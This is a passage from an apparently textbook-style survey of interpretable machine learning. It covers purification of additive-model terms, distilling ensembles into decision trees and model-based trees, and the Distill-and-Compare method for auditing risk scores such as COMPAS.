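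### What purification did to real graphs

Lengerich and colleagues trained a GA2M and an ensemble of depth-two boosted trees to predict deaths in intensive care, using the hospital database MIMIC-III. The GA2M's curve for age looked the same before and after purification, but its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed markedly. Blood urea nitrogen appeared in many pair terms, which had absorbed some of its single-feature effect even though the GA2M fits its single-feature curves before its pair terms.

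Purified curves were sometimes more jagged than the originals. Purification had not changed the model's predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps, where readers were less likely to notice it. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree-based models estimate interactions too noisily, and that constraining the pair terms might improve accuracy.

Purification changed the boosted trees more, because their training does not favour single-feature curves over pair terms. In a model of California house prices, the raw heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, this disappeared and the map separated the influence of Los Angeles from that of San Francisco.

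Purification also matters when testing whether a method can find interactions. An earlier study simulated genetic data with several formulas and concluded that random forests detect interactions poorly. One of its formulas, x₁x₂, was supposed to contain only an interaction, but after purification it also has an effect of 0.5 for each feature. Another, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, has the same pure interaction but single-feature effects of 1.5. Lengerich and colleagues therefore reinterpret the study's results as evidence that forests find interactions more easily when the features also have strong effects of their own.

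### Which cases to average over

The weights in the algorithm represent how common each combination of values is. Lengerich and colleagues compared uniform weights, which treat every cell of the table equally, with empirical weights, which are based on the number of training cases in each cell, and with the sum of the two. On MIMIC-III, the choice of weights changed the shape of the purified risk curve for blood urea nitrogen near 50. In models trained to copy a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, it changed the strength of many effects but not their signs.

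Rare combinations cause much of this sensitivity. Suppose the first three cells each hold 33% of the cases and (1, 1) holds only 1%. Uniform weights give x₁ an effect of 6, but a third of that comes from an output of 10 that almost no case receives. Empirical weights give 4.2, close to the 4 that x₁ adds when x₂ is off. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct choice of weights, but nobody knows it exactly, and with many features most cells are nearly empty.

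In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) instead require a feature's curve plus the constant to equal that feature's partial-dependence curve. The table shows the results of the three approaches for the same outputs and cases.

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA, uniform weights | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Functional ANOVA, empirical weights | 4.2 | 2.2 |
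| Partial dependence | 5.4 | 3.4 |

These results differ because the methods measure different things. Partial dependence describes what the model would do if someone changed x₁ and left x₂ alone. But it can rely heavily on unrealistic cases, and here it weights the cell (1, 1) as if the features were independent, at 12% of the cases instead of the actual 1%. Functional ANOVA with empirical weights describes how the predictions vary among real cases, so its curves include patterns that exist only because features are correlated, such as the U-shaped curves that a distilled student fits to a product of correlated features. A graph should therefore be published with the condition and weights used to produce it.

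Under either condition, separating the terms can reveal effects that a single score per feature hides. Hiabu and colleagues show that a common form of a feature's Shapley value equals the feature's curve plus half of each pair term that includes it, a third of each such three-feature term, and so on. In their example, the function is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the curve for x₁ contributes +0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. These cancel, so the Shapley value is zero and x₁ appears to have no effect.

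An analyst can also delete individual terms. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour added one unit of pay, and men received another 20 units for being men. A boosted-tree model predicted a median pay gap of 29.8. Retraining it without the sex feature left the gap at 29.8, because working hours revealed who was a man. Deleting every term that contained sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.6, about what the difference in hours explains. This use of the method depends on the causal assumption that sex affects pay both directly and through hours.

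### Converting a shallow ensemble exactly

Purification can also turn some ensembles into additive models without training a student. Boosted two-leaf trees form a GAM, and boosted trees of depth two form a GA2M. In general, trees of depth d allow interactions of up to d features.

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, carry out the conversion as follows:

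1. Write each leaf as a rule, with a value that applies when each tested feature lies within a certain interval. Multiply the value by the tree's weight in the ensemble.
2. Group the leaves by which features they test. Add up each group to make one curve, one heat map or one larger table.
3. Purify the terms, starting with the largest.

A single tree with the leaves 0, 4, 2 and 10 shows why the third step is necessary. All four leaves test both features, so the second step puts everything into the heat map and leaves both curves flat. Purification then recovers the constant of 4 and the effects of 3, 2 and 1. The final model makes the same predictions as the tree for every input. For a boosted classifier, the predictions match on the log-odds scale.

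Table size limits the method. With 100 split points per feature, a pair term has about 10,000 cells and a four-feature term has over 100 million. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret ensembles only up to depth three. Some boosting software can restrict which features appear together on a path, which lets an analyst use deeper trees while allowing only pairwise interactions.

The table below shows how much the depth limit reduces accuracy. The first two rows give root mean squared errors on test data for a standard artificial formula and for the logarithm of hourly bike rentals. The other two give AUC for simulated credit decisions and for credit-card defaults in Taiwan.

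| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial formula | 1.423 | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.693 | 0.603 |
| Bike rentals | 0.662 | 0.413 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.417 |
| Credit decisions | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Card defaults | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.775 | 0.774 |

Trees of depth two achieved nearly all of the available accuracy on these problems, and deeper trees overfitted the artificial formula, which has only one interaction. On that formula the depth-two ensemble also clearly beat the EBM, perhaps because each step can add either a curve or a pair. On the other three data sets the two models performed about equally well. GAMI-Net, whose curves are continuous, had an error of only 0.149 on the artificial formula, so the step functions that trees produce were a poor fit for the formula's smooth shapes.

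An exact conversion can be long. The depth-two ensemble for the artificial formula became ten curves and 45 heat maps, although the formula uses only five features and one pair. Yang and colleagues removed the unimportant terms and rescaled the rest to fit the true outcomes. This left the correct five curves and the correct pair, and the error fell to about 0.425. On the Taiwanese data, they first required some curves to only rise or only fall, to match common sense about payment records. Pruning then cut the curves from 18 to 15 and the heat maps from 97 to 24, while the AUC stayed at about 0.772. A pruned model no longer reproduces the ensemble exactly, so the analyst has to measure its fidelity, as with any other student model.

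### Deeper ensembles and dependent features

Hiabu and colleagues provide software that calculates terms of every order for boosted trees, under the partial-dependence condition. In a model of bike rentals, it showed a three-feature effect in which the interaction between hour and temperature was stronger on non-working days. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of interacting features, so the calculation is practical only when the trees are fairly shallow.

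Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, points out that purification needs the distribution of the data as an input to meet Hooker's condition, while an analyst usually has only a sample. For each tree, TreeHFD divides the feature space into a grid at the tree's split points, then uses least squares to find terms that add up to the tree's output and have averages close to zero over the sample. Adding the terms of all the trees gives the terms of the ensemble. Each tree has few split points, so its grid has far fewer empty cells than one grid for the whole ensemble would.

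Bénard applied TreeHFD to boosted ensembles on nine public data sets and kept only curves and pair terms. These accounted for all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the ensembles' outputs, so interactions of three or more features contributed little. The pair terms were also nearly pure, with a correlation of at most 0.07 between any pair term and the curve of either of its features. Terms from TreeSHAP, a popular program for Shapley values, had correlations of up to 0.90. The ensembles' accuracy varied much more than the decomposition's fidelity to them. On one data set the ensemble explained only 20% of the variance in the true outcomes, so a faithful decomposition of it would predict them about as poorly.

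If all the features are categorical, Ferrere and colleagues' method can find Hooker's terms exactly by solving one set of linear equations, which an ordinary computer can do for up to about 10,000 combinations of values. Other methods build the condition into training. GAMI-Tree purifies its pair terms as it fits them, and *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) builds each term from trees that already satisfy the condition.

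### Equally accurate models with different curves

Purification gives one set of graphs for one set of predictions, but two equally accurate models that make slightly different predictions can still have different graphs, even if they are GAMs without any pair terms. On ten classification data sets, Chang and colleagues found average AUCs of 86.6% for EBMs and for boosted two-leaf trees, 86.5% for splines, and 86.4% for a method that favours flat curves. But the models had visibly different curves for some features, including the length of stay and race of defendants in the reoffending data.

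Correlated features make such disagreements more likely. Suppose two yes/no features agree in 99% of cases, and the best model gives them effects of 6 and 4. The predictions of a model with effects of 10 and 0 differ from the best model's only in the other 1% of cases, by 4 each time. Its mean squared error is higher by 0.16, which would be hard to detect in noisy data, but someone reading this model would conclude that the second feature has no effect.

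The problem can arise even without a straight-line relationship between two features. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines *concurvity* as occurring when a sum of curves in other features can approximate some curve in a given feature. A simple check is to see how well an additive model of the other features predicts the fitted values of one feature's curve. If it predicts them well, the data provide little basis for dividing the effect between that feature and the others.

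*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a penalty during training for correlation between the features' contributions. In a test with seven features and severe concurvity, the penalised model picked out the three that the outcome depended on, while the unpenalised model did not. However, a sparser set of curves can hide a bias, as happened with race in Chang and colleagues' greedy model.

The most direct way to detect multiplicity is to train several kinds of GAM, confirm that their test accuracy is similar, and plot their curves together. Error bars from one method can't replace this comparison, because every resampled model shares that method's bias toward smooth, flat or stepped curves. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) searches more systematically by approximating the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest possible. For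 a set of intensive-care records, it sampled 100 models with losses within about 1% of the best. Many of their curves followed the same general trend, but some varied. A rise that appears in all 100 curves is more trustworthy than one that appears in a few.

Removing a feature and retraining shows whether other features can replace it, but the analyst should check the result for subgroups as well as overall. When Chang and colleagues removed race from an EBM that predicted incomes, the model's loss rose by only 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 Native Americans in the data.

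Chang and colleagues also tested whether each method could recover known curves. They fitted a GAM to real data, used it to generate new outcomes, and trained other GAMs on those outcomes. Each method tended to do best on data generated by its own kind of model. Trees, for instance, produced a jump in the risk curve for blood pressure at 225 even when the true curve was a smooth spline. Splines were the most likely to predict accurately while learning the wrong curves, especially when the true curves had jumps. An analyst can use the same test to check a surprising pattern in a graph, by generating outcomes from a model without that pattern and seeing whether the training method still produces it.

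## Decision trees as students, alone and with additive models in their leaves

Curves and heat maps cannot show how three or more features act together, and a teacher with many interacting pairs of features needs many heat maps. A decision tree can represent such effects because the output in each leaf can depend on every feature tested on the path to it. This makes trees the main alternative to additive models as readable students. But a single tree needs many leaves to follow a gradual change, and it can look quite different when rebuilt on slightly different cases.

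### Labelling more cases at each split

An ordinary tree's lower tests are based on very few cases, because each split divides the cases that remain. The heart-disease data that Craven and Shavlik used cover 303 patients, and cross-validation left about 273 for training. After three even splits, each node holds about 34 patients. A student tree can avoid this shortage because the teacher can label as many new cases as the algorithm generates.

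Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. Replace the labels of the training cases with the network's outputs.
2. For each unsplit node, multiply the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. Split the node with the highest product.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach this node, generate extra cases that satisfy all the tests on the path to it, and label them with the network.
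4. Choose the best test for the node using all these cases.
5. Repeat until the tree has 15 tests, or until almost every case in each remaining node belongs to one class.

The product in the second step measures how much a node adds to the tree's total disagreement with the network. If 10% of cases reach a node and the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, those disagreements make up 5% of all cases. If 40% of cases reach another node and the tree disagrees on a tenth of them, the figure is only 4%, so the algorithm expands that node later.

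TREPAN also allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which can replace several ordinary tests. The table compares its trees with those from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the recorded labels. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases classified correctly.

| | Network's accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
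|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The distilled trees were more accurate on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but one TREPAN test can contain several conditions, so counting tests understates their size. If we count conditions instead, the distilled protein tree had 36 and the ordinary one 155, while the other three distilled trees had slightly or considerably more than their ordinary counterparts.

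TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so many of its extra cases combine values that never occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead model the training data as a mixture of clusters, with a normal distribution for each feature in each cluster. The features are independent within a cluster, but the differences between clusters preserve some of their correlation. For a node deep in the tree, the algorithm cuts off these distributions at the limits set by earlier tests, so every case it draws reaches the node. An older method, Breiman and Shang's *born-again trees*, draws cases from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node, which after five even splits is 31 of every 32.

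Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, the standard tree algorithm, on 12 combinations of data set and teacher. Their trees matched the teacher more closely every time, but the margin varied widely. For a forest trained on prostate-cancer data, their tree agreed with the teacher with an F1 score of 0.900 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.818 for CART's. For a forest that classifies skin diseases, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967. The forest in their main example, which predicts diabetes risk, had an F1 score of only 0.24 when measured on the true outcomes.

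### Why the trees change

The usual algorithm picks the best test at each node and never reconsiders it. When two tests are almost equally good, a small change in the cases can change which one it picks, and every test further down may then change too.

Suppose the outputs in the four cells are 0, 4, 3.9 and 10 instead of 0, 4, 2 and 10, with equal numbers of cases in each. A first test on x₁ reduces the variance by 6.4, and a first test on x₂ reduces it by 6.1. A sample with a slightly different mix of cases could therefore put x₂ at the top. If the tree continues to four leaves, it makes the same predictions whichever test comes first. If it stops after one test, two analysts with slightly different samples could disagree about whether x₁ or x₂ has the most influence on the teacher's output.

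More queries reduce this problem but may not remove it. For the diabetes forest, Bastani and colleagues built ten trees from different random cases and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. The share of matching positions rose from 52% with 2,000 cases per split to 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, it rose from 22% to 25%.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of cases grows, their tree's predictions converge to those of the tree that the same greedy algorithm would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that no two tests are exactly tied. It does not establish how many cases are enough, or whether the tree built from unlimited data resembles the teacher.

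### Choosing the number of queries

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, decide statistically how many queries to make at each node. They generate new cases by making small random changes to the real cases that reach the node, then label the new cases with the teacher. Next they score every candidate split with the Gini index, which measures how mixed the classes are on each side.

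Let Δ be the gap between the scores of the best test and a rival after n cases. The gap is approximately normal, with a variance of σ²/n. A second sample of n cases would give another gap with the same variance, so the difference between the two gaps has a variance of 2σ²/n. The best test is likely to win again if

|Δ| > z_α √(2σ²/n)

Here α is the chance of a reversal that the analyst will accept, and z_α is the corresponding point of the normal distribution, 1.28 for a chance of 10%. If the gap is too small, the current estimate of a reversal, p, indicates how many cases to aim for:

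n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²

If 1,000 cases give a 30% chance of a reversal (z = 0.52), the algorithm needs about 6,000 cases to bring the chance down to 10%. A gap half as large would require four times as many. With several competing tests, the algorithm adds up their chances of winning to get an upper limit on the chance that any of them wins. It drops clearly inferior tests early and stops at a maximum number of cases, since two nearly equal tests could otherwise keep it running almost indefinitely.

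Zhou and colleagues tried this on a forest of 100 trees trained on 1,000 simulated cases. They distilled the same forest 100 times, using new random cases each time. With a maximum of 10,000 cases per split, the five-layer trees varied in structure, but with a maximum of a million they all had the same structure. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time with either maximum, so a good fidelity score is not evidence that a second tree would have the same structure.

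Real data were harder. In one application, the teacher was a forest that predicted the diagnoses of 836 patients from their answers to 88 depression-screening questions. The distilled tree needed answers to at most five questions and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 generated cases per split, about 600 for every real patient, only 86 of 100 repetitions produced the most common tree structure.

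More queries can also make a tree reproduce the teacher's noise in fine detail. When the teacher is a random forest, Zhou and colleagues test whether its predictions within a node vary more than they would by chance if the true value were constant there. If they do not, further splits would probably fit noise in the forest's training data. In 500 simulations where the truth was a single step, the test supported the first split in all but three cases and never supported a further split. On the depression data and on records of reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth before the test would have stopped them, so they left out some of the forest's real signal.

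All these repetitions used the same forest. A forest trained on a new sample of patients might still lead to a different tree, and Zhou and colleagues leave this source of variation to later work.

### A switch that reverses a slope

Additive students and ordinary trees both fail to capture some interactions. Suppose the teacher's output is x when a switch is on and −x when it is off. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the switch be on half the time, independently of x. The output then has mean zero and variance 1/3.

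An additive student explains none of this variance. At any value of x, the outputs x and −x are equally common, so the best curve for x is flat. The average output is also zero at each switch position, so the student predicts zero for every case.

A *model-based tree* fits a small model, such as a linear or additive one, in each leaf. Here, a tree with one split on the switch reproduces the teacher exactly. The leaf where the switch is on contains a line with a slope of +1, and the other leaf contains a line with a slope of −1.

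An ordinary tree has a constant in each leaf, so it must approximate the two lines with steps. Suppose it splits on the switch and then divides x into k equal bins on each side. Each bin has a width of 2/k, and a uniform variable has a variance of its width squared divided by 12, which leaves

(2/k)² / 12 = 1 / (3k²)

With k bins per side, the unexplained variance is 1/k² of the original, so the tree explains a fraction 1 − 1/k². Two bins per side explain 75%, five explain 96%, and ten explain 99%. The tree therefore needs 20 leaves to reach 99% fidelity, whereas the model-based tree reaches exact fidelity with two.

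A greedy algorithm may not find the 20 leaves, because no first split reduces the error. Splitting on the switch or cutting x at any point leaves an average of zero on both sides, since positive and negative outputs balance. An algorithm that splits only when the error falls will stop with a single leaf. In a finite sample, chance makes one of the cuts look best, and its position is arbitrary. Generating more cases does not help, because all the candidate splits are truly tied. If the algorithm cut x at zero by chance, a split on the switch would be useful on both sides, and four leaves would explain 75%.

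The model-based tree avoids this problem by comparing fitted models instead of averages. For each candidate split, it fits a separate model on each side and adds up their errors. Splitting on the switch reduces the error from 1/3 to zero with two leaves. Splitting x at zero lets the switch have a different effect on each side, which removes three-quarters of the error. Removing 99% of the error by splitting x into equal bins would take ten leaves.

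A GA2M could also represent this teacher, with a single pair term for x and the switch. The tree has a greater advantage when the switch changes the effects of many features. If the switch reversed the slopes of 12 features, a GA2M would need 12 pair terms, while the tree would still need only one split.

### Additive models in the leaves

Effects within a leaf are rarely linear. If the leaves can contain only linear models, the tree has to split for every bend in a curve as well as for every interaction, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a split reflects a bend or an interaction. In *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) therefore put additive models in the leaves, with a spline for each numerical feature. The remaining error in a node should then come mainly from interactions.

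Their method, SLIM, fits such a tree to a teacher's predictions, using log-odds for yes/no outcomes. It tries every feature and many split points, which takes a lot of computation. With 100 features and 50 split points each, a single node has 5,000 candidate splits and requires 10,000 fitted models, one for each side of each split. To reduce this work, SLIM sorts each splitting feature into bins and stores, for each bin, the sums used in least squares. It then fits the model on one side of a split by adding up the stored sums for the bins on that side. When there are many more cases than features, this cuts the work by a factor close to the number of bins.

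The table gives results on test data for three teachers made with XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. Each figure is a share of variance explained. The first two data sets came from artificial formulas, and the bike data are logarithms of hourly rentals.

| | Leaves | Fidelity | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | 1 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
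| Formula with interactions | 32 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Same formula, pruned tree | 12 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| Bike rentals | 3 | 0.986 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

For the additive formula, pruning removed every split, so SLIM became an ordinary additive student. For the formula with interactions, pruning from 32 leaves to 12 reduced fidelity only slightly, but the student's mean squared error against the true outcomes rose from 0.289 to 0.355. The pruned tree is still a lot to read, because 12 leaves with ten features each can contain up to 120 curves.

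Hu and colleagues explain a split by measuring how much each feature's curve changes between the parent node and its two children. In the switch example, the parent's curve for x is flat and the children's curves slope in opposite directions, so x accounts for all of the change. In the bike data, the first split separates working days from other days, and the hour accounts for more than 98% of the change, because only working days have rush-hour peaks. The tree then splits working days by temperature. Cold weather reduces rentals, but less in the morning rush hour than at other times. This interaction involves three features, so a GA2M could not represent it fully.

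Hu and colleagues also distilled a teacher that predicts defaults on a million mortgages. The student reproduced 96.7% of the variance in the teacher's log-odds, and both had an AUC of 0.805 on test data. On the training data, the teacher's AUC was 0.851 and the student's 0.816, so the student appears to have overfit less than the teacher. The student's first split separated borrowers who were behind on their payments from those who were up to date, mostly because credit score and loan-to-value ratio had different effects in the two groups.

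Hu and colleagues say that trees fitted to a teacher's outputs are more stable than trees fitted to the original outcomes, because the teacher has averaged out much of the noise. They give no measurements of this, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that nearly tied splits can still make the trees unstable. The method's predictions also jump at the boundaries between leaves. One split in the mortgage tree divides delinquent borrowers at a credit score of about 640, so borrowers with scores of 639 and 641 get predictions from different sets of curves, and the difference between those predictions could come from the tree alone.

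### Four ways to choose a split

SLIM's exhaustive search is biased toward features with many possible split points, because they have more chances than a yes/no feature to appear to give a good split by chance. Three older algorithms for model-based trees reduce this bias by choosing a feature with a statistical test before looking for a split point. GUIDE tests whether the signs of a node's residuals depend on a feature. MOB tests whether the coefficients of the node's model vary with the feature. CTree tests for a simpler, linear association between the feature and the model's residuals.

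Herbinger and Dandl compared the four algorithms as students, with linear models in the leaves. They used three artificial formulas, 1,000 training cases and 100 repetitions. The teachers were XGBoost and a simpler model of the correct form.

One formula resembles the switch example. The slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes/no feature and on whether x₁ is above its average, so a tree with four leaves and a linear model in each can reproduce the formula. With the least strict stopping rule and the XGBoost teacher, SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves in every repetition. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂, like the tree in the switch example that keeps splitting on x instead of on the switch. They needed many more leaves, in numbers that varied widely between repetitions, and still had lower fidelity. With equal numbers of leaves, MOB did better than CTree, possibly because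 its test is better at detecting abrupt changes.

In another formula, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the slope changes gradually. With each feature uniform between −1 and 1, the product 3x₂x₃ accounts for 15% of the variance. A tree that divides the range of x₂ or x₃ evenly into L leaves misses 1/L² of this share, so two leaves should explain 96.2% of the total variance, and 16 leaves 99.9%. The trees came very close to these figures. With the simpler teacher, SLIM's fidelity was 96.3% with about two leaves and 99.9% with about 16. All four algorithms performed about equally well here, but all needed many leaves. A GA2M needs only one heat map for this interaction, and Herbinger and Dandl recommend considering one when interactions are smooth.

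The number of leaves can depend heavily on the stopping rule. In SLIM and GUIDE, the analyst sets the minimum improvement that justifies a split. On the smooth formula, lowering this minimum from 15% to 5% increased SLIM's average from 2 leaves to 16. At 10%, the number ranged from 5 to 16 between repetitions, so two analysts with the same settings could get trees of very different sizes. Changing the significance levels that control MOB and CTree had much less effect.

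Herbinger and Dandl also checked whether two trees with the same number of leaves divided new cases in the same way. By this measure, MOB and CTree were often more stable on a formula that mixed smooth and abrupt interactions, and also on the smooth formula with the XGBoost teacher when the trees were smaller. But on the mixed formula, SLIM and GUIDE had slightly higher fidelity for their size because they split more often on the yes/no features.

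Herbinger and Dandl therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding distinct subgroups, and MOB or CTree when smooth interactions dominate. They base this on tests using formulas with three or four features. Real data with many correlated features would have many more splits that are nearly tied, so the trees could be less stable than in these tests.

### Boosting model-based trees into an additive model

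Hu and colleagues' GAMI-Tree also uses model-based trees, but adds up many small ones to make a GA2M. The reader sees only the resulting curves and pair terms. GAMI-Tree learns from the true outcomes, so it is not a distillation method, although an analyst could train it on a teacher's outputs instead.

It uses two kinds of tree:

- A tree for a single feature splits on that feature and fits a straight line in it within each leaf.
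- A tree for a pair splits on one feature and fits a straight or bent line in the other.

At each step, GAMI-Tree fits a tree for every candidate feature or pair, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and adds 20% of its output to the model. A penalty keeps the slopes from becoming too steep. In the switch example, each tree would split on the switch and fit the two lines. Without the penalty, m trees would leave 0.8^m of the output unexplained, or 0.64^m of the variance, so 11 trees would explain more than 99% of the variance. The finished pair term consists of two nearly straight lines, which an EBM would approximate with steps.

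In Hu and colleagues' simulation with all 45 pairwise products, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the results, so the version with uncorrelated features mainly compares GAMI-Tree's lines with the EBM's steps. With 50,000 cases, half of them used for training, the mean squared error was 0.318 for the EBM and 0.287 for GAMI-Tree after a single round. Noise accounts for 0.25 of each figure, so GAMI-Tree's avoidable error was little more than half the EBM's. With 500,000 cases, the two models were almost equal. Lines can therefore help when data are limited, but steps do almost as well with enough data. The formula was also mostly smooth, which favours lines.

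In 2023, Hu and colleagues presented essentially the same algorithm as GAMI-Lin-T and averaged its results over ten random splits of the data. The table shows mean squared errors for four formulas with 50,000 cases. In the correlated versions, the features that matter have pairwise correlations of 0.5.

| | EBM | GAMI-Lin-T | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 products, uncorrelated | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.528 |
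| All 45 products, correlated | 0.891 | 0.318 | 0.658 |
| Eight varied pairs, uncorrelated | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.396 |
| Eight varied pairs, correlated | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves, uncorrelated | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.441 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves, correlated | 0.505 | 0.286 | 0.476 |
| Three-feature interactions, uncorrelated | 0.685 | 0.603 | 0.497 |
| Three-feature interactions, correlated | 0.953 | 0.372 | 0.603 |

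The large gains over the EBM all occur when features are correlated, where repeated rounds of fitting and a better pair filter help most. XGBoost can represent interactions of any order, but it had the lowest error only for three-feature interactions among uncorrelated features. When the features are correlated, part of a three-feature interaction resembles curves and pair terms, which GAMI-Lin-T can fit.

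Repetition also corrected some misleading curves. On the formula with correlated features and three-feature interactions, the EBM and GAMI-Tree's first round both gave one of the irrelevant features a U-shaped curve. GAMI-Tree's second round gave it an almost opposite curve, and the two cancelled out, but the false effect remained in the EBM.

These experiments predate the greedy steps and smoothing in current EBM software, so the gap may now be different. The gap was already small on real data. On a million mortgages, GAMI-Lin-T had an average AUC of 0.856, the EBM 0.853 and XGBoost 0.861, each with a standard deviation of 0.003.

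### Trees beside additive students

In the 2023 version of their study, Tan and colleagues compared distilled additive models with trees and other explanations that represent interactions explicitly. The distilled models were generally the most accurate of the additive explanations. Trees and other non-additive explanations tended to match the teacher even more closely, but practitioners made better use of the additive ones.

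In Henckaerts and colleagues' car-insurance tests, trees of depth four had lower fidelity to the ensembles than GA2Ms did, even though only the trees were trained on the ensembles' outputs.

A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, and these explain less of the teacher's output as more features have gradual effects of their own. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Sixteen leaves can divide each feature into four bins, which explains 1 − 1/4², or 94%, of the variance. If the output is the sum of four such features, 16 leaves allow only two bins per feature and explain 75%. An additive student reproduces both sums exactly, as does a model-based tree with a single linear leaf. The model-based tree needs only one more leaf to reproduce the switch.

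## Auditing a hidden scoring model with two additive models

Most distillation methods let the analyst choose which cases to send to the teacher. An auditor of a commercial risk score often cannot, because the owner does not allow queries. The auditor may have only a table of past cases, with each person's score, some features, and the outcome. The table may lack features that the score uses, and it may cover different people from the owner's training data.

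Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare to audit hidden scoring models. It uses two additive models, a *mimic model* that predicts the scores and an *outcome model* that predicts the true outcomes. If their curves for a feature differ, the score may give that feature more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

### Subtracting one model from the other

The audit has five steps:

1. Check how the score relates to the log-odds of the outcome. If the relationship is not a straight line, transform the scores until it is.
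2. Train the mimic model on the scores by least squares.
3. Train the outcome model on the recorded outcomes, with the same cases, the same features and the same kind of additive model.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's curve.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each difference, and investigate the places where it excludes zero.

The transformation puts both models on a common scale. If 20% of the people with a score of 7 reoffend, a 7 becomes log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.4. Tan and colleagues audited a Chicago police score that was nearly unrelated to the outcome below 350 and rose sharply with it above that. This may be because the score's owner stretched part of the scale, or because the people in the audit data differ from those in the training data. The transformation removes such distortions, but it also hides whether the score overstates everyone's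 risk. The audit can therefore show that a score is too high for some people relative to others, but not that it is too high overall.

To calculate the intervals, Tan and colleagues set aside a random 15% of the cases for testing and split the rest into training and validation cases several times, averaging the resulting curves. They repeat the whole process with new test cases and measure how much the averages vary. If m and o are the heights of the two curves at some value of a feature, the variance of their difference is

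Var(m − o) = Var(m) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(m, o)

Both models use the same splits, so an unusual sample tends to move both curves in the same direction, and the covariance term allows for this. If each curve has a standard error of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.14, and its 95% interval is about ±0.20. Each interval covers a single value of the feature, so an auditor who checks 60 ages should expect about three intervals to exclude zero by chance, although Tan and colleagues' variance estimate is deliberately high.

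Subtraction works because each prediction is a sum with one term per feature. The difference between two predictions is also such a sum, so one graph can show everything that a feature contributes to the disagreement. Two decision trees have no matching parts. If one tests age first and the other tests prior arrests first, their nodes don't correspond. An auditor could still subtract their predictions, but two trees with 16 leaves each can divide the cases into as many as 256 groups, each with its own difference. Tan, Caruana and colleagues also rejected trees in an earlier version of the work, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, because the trees' instability could lead to false findings of bias.

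### Two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One score came from a formula that other researchers had proposed for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer's main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if a secondary reason was the sight of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 records from 2012, each with 40 features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero.

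This was an easy test. The formula is additive and has no noise, and the data contained everything it uses, so a linear model reproduced the scores just as well.

The Chicago police score, a harder test, rates how likely a person is to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released data with 16 features and said the score uses only eight of them. The mimic model, trained with all 16, had clear effects for those eight and almost flat curves for the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for the unused features were not flat, so these features contained information about shootings that the score left out.

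A score can treat racial groups differently even if its curve for race is flat, because other features, such as neighbourhood, can stand in for race. If those features are missing from the audit data, the curve for race will pick up part of their effect. Tan and colleagues therefore include race and sex in both models even if the score does not use them.

### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and matched them with records of later offences. The audit data cover 6,172 defendants and six features.

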